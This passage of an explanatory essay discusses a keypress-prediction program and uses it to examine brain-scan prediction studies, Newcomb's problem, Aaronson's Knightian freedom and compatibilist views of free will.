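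A rough calculation also counts against the idea that the scans simply picked up activity left over from the previous press. Suppose the scan identifies the previous press with accuracy a, and people switch 64.7% of the time. Predicting a switch every time would then give an accuracy of 0.647a + 0.353(1 − a) for the next press. To reach 60%, a would have to be about 84%. Soon's team got no more than about 75%, even from the motor cortex a few seconds after a press.

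So the scanner was probably not just reading the last press. However, the reply does not include the analysis with all four pairs balanced, and it calls the extra statistical tests that Lages and colleagues had requested unnecessary. It also accepts that neighboring choices must be connected somehow, since a choice has to come from something. The two sides disagreed only about whether the early signal was a record of the last choice or a stage of the next one.

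Rusconi and Valleriani (2016) later raised a different doubt in *Predict or classify*. They simulated random decisions between two equal options, with signals that held no information about the coming choice. When they lined up the simulated trials at the moment of the final event, as scan researchers do with the decision, standard learning programs classified the trials with better than chance accuracy using signals from long before that moment. Researchers can line trials up this way only after they know when each decision happened. The oracle doesn't have this advantage, because it makes each guess before the key is pressed. In that respect, it is closer than the scans to the card that Aaronson said would convince him.

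The published comparisons also leave out the most useful version of Aaronson's test, which would predict each press in advance from past presses, from the scan, and from both together. The scan might add less than expected. Suppose past presses predict single presses with 64% accuracy and the scan with 60%, with independent errors. The two predictions would agree on 53% of presses and be right on 73% of those. Agreement would therefore identify the more reliable predictions, but overall accuracy would stay at 64% because past presses would still be the better guide when the two disagreed.

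## What does it show about free will?

Aaronson described his program in the 2006 lecture to concede a point about Newcomb's problem. He had argued that nobody could reliably predict a person's choice in the problem without, in effect, copying that person. A student thought that limited data would usually be enough, and the program supported the student's view.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick popularized Newcomb's problem in 1969. One box contains $1,000, and a second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take both boxes or only the second. A Predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the second box if it expected the person to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected them to take both. The Predictor has played thousands of times and has never been wrong.

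Both choices seem obviously right. The money is already in place, and the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the second alone, which favors taking both. But everyone who took only the second box found a million dollars, while everyone who took both left with $1,000. Aaronson's students cast one vote for taking both boxes, nine for taking only the second and nine for calling the question meaningless, though many voted more than once.

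Aaronson would take only the second box. He argues that people can base the choice on anything, such as the number of letters in their first-grade teacher's name, so a Predictor that is never wrong would have to know everything about them. Aaronson called predicting a person this well "you-complete", by analogy with the "complete" problems of computer science, which are the hardest in their class. The Predictor would need a simulation so accurate that it amounted to a second copy of the person.

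If so, someone deciding which boxes to take can't tell whether they are the original or the copy. Aaronson points out in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that pinching yourself doesn't help, because the copy would do the same. If the copy decides to take both boxes, the Predictor leaves the second one empty, so it is better to take only the second.

The keypress program predicts a player's keypresses using only 64 counts, without copying the player. But it is right only on average, in one narrow task, and after the player has repeated that task many times. A forecaster with 70% accuracy would have about one chance in 10¹⁵⁵ of getting through a thousand games of Newcomb's problem without an error, so the program is no substitute for the Predictor that Aaronson described.

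The student's objection is stronger if the Predictor can make mistakes, and Aaronson said in the lecture that there would still be a paradox if it were right only 90% of the time. Many people have a settled opinion about the two boxes, and a forecaster could learn a person's opinion without knowing much else about that person. *Notes on can you control the past* suggests that a predictor may need only the procedure a person applies to a simple problem, not the whole person. Aaronson's claim is really about the hardest cases, such as the person who counts the letters in a teacher's name.

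In some of those cases, even a copy wouldn't be enough. One commenter on Aaronson's blog post *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* suggested basing the choice on a last-moment observation of something outside the solar system. The Predictor would then have to simulate part of the universe as well as the person.

Aaronson's reason for choosing one box is that you might be the Predictor's simulation of yourself. That reason also fails if the Predictor is only a table of 64 counts, because such a table can't simulate a person. The case for one box then has to rest on the larger payout.

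### What 70% accuracy would be worth

Suppose the Predictor is right with probability q, whichever choice the person makes. The average winnings are:

one box: q × $1,000,000

both boxes: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000

At 70% accuracy, taking one box is worth $700,000 on average and taking both is worth $301,000. The two choices are worth the same at 50.05% accuracy, so even the 53.3% that Hagelbarger's machine achieved at matching pennies would favor taking one box.

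Overall accuracy can be misleading here. If 70% of people take one box, a forecaster can reach 70% by predicting one box for everybody. The second box is then always full, so people who take both get $1,001,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if the forecaster's accuracy with people who take one box and its accuracy with people who take both add up to more than 100.1%. This forecaster's accuracies are 100% and 0%, which add up to only 100%.

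Many people who would take both boxes accept the calculation but don't think it should guide the choice. Coelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, quotes two principles that the philosopher Arif Ahmed uses to explain the disagreement. Under the evidential principle, a rational person does whatever is the best evidence that they will get what they want. Taking one box is good evidence of a million dollars, so the calculation is the right guide. Under the causal principle, a rational person does what they think will cause them to get what they want. Taking one box doesn't put any money in it. If the second box is full with probability p, and the choice can't change p, then taking only that box is worth $1,000,000p on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

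The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that people who take only one end up richer. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes a common defense that people who take both boxes are doing their best to win and can't help it if the Predictor favors irrational people. The keypress program can't settle this dispute, because both sides can agree on how accurate the Predictor is.

Flipping a coin is the simplest defense against the program, but it reduces a person's winnings in Newcomb's problem. Aaronson considered a person who takes one box with probability p, facing a Predictor that knows p and fills the second box with the same probability. The average winnings are $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. Flipping a fair coin wins $500,500 on average, about half as much as always taking one box.

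### "Free will" and "freedom"

In the lecture, Aaronson said that unpredictability seemed necessary for free will but not sufficient. If people could predict a box's output without looking inside it, they would probably agree that the box had no free will. In his 2013 essay, he separated two ideas that the phrase "free will" combines. One is that nothing outside a person fixes their choices. The other is that the choices are really theirs. He thought science could not test the second idea, because a skeptic could always say that God or a demon really made the choices, and no observation could disprove this.

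Aaronson used the word "freedom" for a version of the first idea that science might be able to test. A system is free in this sense if outside observers can't even give reliable probabilities for what it will do. This is called Knightian unpredictability, after the economist Frank Knight. A roulette wheel doesn't have it, because its odds are known.

The distinction is Aaronson's answer to an old argument that free will makes no sense because every choice is either determined or random. In the lecture, he objected that "random" means having a probability distribution, and some events might have several possible outcomes but no distribution over them. A student asked whether an observer could work out the distribution by simulating the person many times and recording their choices. Aaronson replied that the interesting case is when, as in real life, nobody gets repeated trials. A keypress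 game consists of hundreds of repeated trials, so it is poorly suited to looking for Knightian unpredictability.

Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible* explains where Aaronson thinks such unpredictability might come from. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. Some states left over from the early universe might never have been measured, and might not even have reliable probabilities. Aaronson calls these "freebits". If one affected a brain cell, chaotic activity in the brain could amplify the effect until it changed a decision. Aaronson remains skeptical of the idea, and argues only that known physics doesn't rule it out.

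Aaronson accepts what he calls weak compatibilism, the view that people could have free will even in a universe where impersonal laws govern everything they do. He rejects strong compatibilism, which says that a person could have free will even if someone built a machine that predicted all their choices, or at least gave accurate probabilities for them, and let the person check the predictions afterwards.

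*A computer scientist finds the question of free will uninteresting* (2019) objects that Aaronson confuses predictability with determinism. Physical causes could determine everything a person does even if no machine could ever collect enough information to predict it. Aaronson replied by email that determinism is a feature of a description, since anyone can make a theory deterministic by adding hidden variables. He considers it a question about the world whether someone can predict a person without destroying them. His reply gives a good reason to study predictability, but it doesn't show that people who worry about determinism are worrying about the wrong thing.

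### Coins, atoms and people

Aaronson calls a system "mechanistic" if it isn't free in his sense. An outside observer, using any method that the laws of physics allow, can learn to predict a mechanistic system as well as probabilities permit. An appendix to the essay makes this more precise with two small numbers, ε (epsilon) for the error allowed in the predictions and δ (delta) for the allowed chance of failure. For a choice between two keys, the idea can be written as:

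P( |predicted probability − correct probability| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

If the correct probability of f is 70% and ε is 0.01, the observer's estimate must be between 69% and 71%. If δ is 0.001, the observer can miss that range at most once in a thousand attempts. A system is mechanistic if an observer can meet both limits however small ε and δ are.

The definition is about how accurate the probabilities are, which can be very different from how many guesses the oracle gets right. A player could watch a fresh radioactive atom every minute, each with a 50% chance of decaying in that minute, and press f if it decays and d if it doesn't. The oracle would be right about half the time, as it would be against a coin. But the atom is mechanistic, because physicists can state the correct probability and there is nothing more to learn. Aaronson uses the radioactive atom as his standard example of unpredictability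 that has nothing to do with freedom.

Other mechanistic ways of choosing keys produce almost any score:

| How the keys are chosen | Oracle's long-run rate | Mechanistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly alternating f and d | close to 100% | yes |
| Odd and even digits of π | about 50% | yes |
| Decay of radioactive atoms | about 50% | yes |
| Opposite of a second copy's guess | 0% | yes |
| A typical person's choice | about 70% | unknown |

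The digits of π are predictable to anyone who recognizes them. The oracle fails to predict them only because it looks for habits in the last five keys. So a score of 50%, like the one Aaronson's student achieved, doesn't show that a player is free, or even that the player's keypresses are random.

A score of 70% doesn't show that a person is mechanistic either. The oracle can reach that score if a player is completely predictable on 40% of presses and it does no better than chance on the rest. Those other presses might have exact probabilities of one half, like the atom, or no reliable probabilities at all, and the score would be the same. Keypresses are also a tiny part of what people do, and a program that gave perfect probabilities for them still couldn't predict other choices, such as whom the player will marry.

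A longer game wouldn't solve the problem. A reader of the blog post in which Aaronson announced the essay asked how anyone could tell a Knightian event from an ordinary random one. The reader imagined two photons reaching a laboratory from deep space, only one of them with a Knightian state, and couldn't see how their measurements would differ. In Aaronson's account, the photons differ in where they came from and what anyone could have known about them, and a list of keypresses doesn't contain that kind of information.

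### The score as a measure of free will

Players often take a lower prediction rate to mean more free will. Aaronson encouraged this, at least jokingly, when he invited his readers to test their free will against Merrill's page. The Magnet claims, more carefully, that the game tests a person's ability to be unpredictable.

The popular reading has a serious version. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes a game that Aaronson proposed in a talk, in which a judge questions a person and a computer model of that person's brain and tries to tell them apart. The size of the smallest program that could reproduce the person's answers would indicate how unpredictable those answers were. The article suggests treating this size as an amount of free will. It compares the idea with work by the physicists Jonathan Barrett and Nicolas Gisin, who measure an experimenter's freedom in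 bits. An experimenter who could have chosen any of 1,000 measurements, but is restricted to 500, has lost one bit.

The oracle's score doesn't measure freedom in this sense, because a predictable player can still press either key. If a lower score meant more free will, a coin would have more of it than most people, and a player could gain some by memorizing the digits of π and using them to choose keys. A simple program would have the most if it ran a second copy of the oracle and always pressed the key that the copy didn't predict.

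Scientific American makes a similar point about toddlers, who can go through a phase of answering "no" to every question. Their answers are easy to predict, yet they say "no" to exercise their will, and nobody knows when they will stop. Likewise, if a player holds down f to see what happens, the program will soon be right almost every time, even though the player can stop whenever they like.

The Magnet's description is more accurate, but the score measures only how well a player avoids the kinds of pattern that one program can find.

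### Predictable people and sealed envelopes

Aaronson discusses an objection to his own view, which he calls the Advertiser Objection. People are so predictable in practice that advertisers can make a living from manipulating them, so there seems to be little reason to believe in Knightian freedom. The 70% score looks like more evidence for the objection. Aaronson replies, as he did to the brain scans, that partial predictability is nothing new. He asks whether an outside observer could predict all of a person's behavior, at least by giving accurate probabilities. A person could be free in his sense while acting from habit most of the time.

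The reply is consistent, but it makes freedom hard to disprove. However well a program did, a defender could say that the freedom was in the choices it failed to predict. Those choices would count against freedom only if someone could show that they had reliable probabilities too.

People sometimes also defend free will by pointing out that anyone who hears a prediction can do the opposite. The student who asked about a "you-oracle" in the lecture had this in mind. Players on Pearce's page can make the program wrong by reading each guess off the diagram and pressing the other key. The same program might get 70% right if it hid its guesses.

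Even a simple device can defy predictions in this way. If a lamp is wired to turn on whenever someone types "off" and to stay off whenever someone types "on", every prediction typed into it will be wrong, but nobody would say the lamp has free will. Anyone who knows the wiring can still predict what the lamp will do by writing the prediction on paper instead of typing it.

In Aaronson's test of whether a person is predictable, a forecaster seals a prediction in an envelope and opens it after the person chooses. In a 2016 talk, he imagined being told to write a paper, writing it, and then seeing the identical paper taken out of an envelope. If quantum effects made an exact prediction impossible, the envelope would instead contain a program that drew papers from the right probability distribution. This would be harder to check, but enough trials could show that the program was very well calibrated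 to him. The oracle runs a small version of the envelope test when it predicts a person's next keypress, and it is right about 70% of the time.

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) agrees with Aaronson that quantum randomness adds no freedom to decisions. He argues that even a completely deterministic decision-maker can be unable to predict its own decisions, and that this is why people feel free. Aaronson's envelope tests whether someone else can predict a person's decisions, so Lloyd could be right about why people feel free even if the envelope always contained the correct answer.

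### Prediction without control

Some critics think Aaronson shouldn't connect unpredictability with free will at all. Predicting someone's choice doesn't control it. One reader of the essay gave the example of a person about to eat a berry who realizes it is poisonous. The person will certainly not eat it, and this certainty is a sign of control. If they might still eat it, they would have less control over what they did.

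Aaronson answered that he had never equated Knightian unpredictability with free will, and had chosen a separate word for the unpredictability to avoid that confusion. He thinks the two are indirectly related, as intelligent behavior is to consciousness. Behaving intelligently isn't the same as being conscious, but people still look at how something behaves to judge whether it is conscious.

His answer explains why predictability might be useful evidence, but it doesn't address the berry example. A friend could seal the prediction "won't eat it" in an envelope and be right every time. That prediction would pass Aaronson's test, yet it would only show that the person notices poison and wants to live. To threaten free will, a prediction would have to succeed without depending on the person's reasons, or at least cover choices that those reasons don't settle.

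The philosopher Carl Hoefer, whom Aaronson quotes in the essay, gives compatibilists a further argument. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics and the state of the world at any one time fix the state at every other time, earlier or later. It is therefore just as legitimate to treat the past as following from people's choices as to treat their choices as following from the past, which is what people usually do. On this view, people can regard their actions as determined by themselves.

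The same reasoning applies to predictions. A forecaster who works out a choice from earlier facts has found out what the person will decide, but the person still decides. Aaronson borrows Hoefer's idea about the past but doesn't draw this conclusion, because he thinks a machine able to predict everything a person did would leave no room for free will. For a strong compatibilist, the threat would depend on how the machine reached its predictions. If it followed the person's own reasoning, its success would threaten free will no more than the friend's envelope does.

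Keypresses are an odd case for compatibilists, because a player has no reason to press f rather than d. The player does have a reason to avoid patterns but produces them anyway, which is a small failure of control, like being unable to hold a hand perfectly still. A player who cares enough about avoiding patterns can choose each key by flipping a coin.
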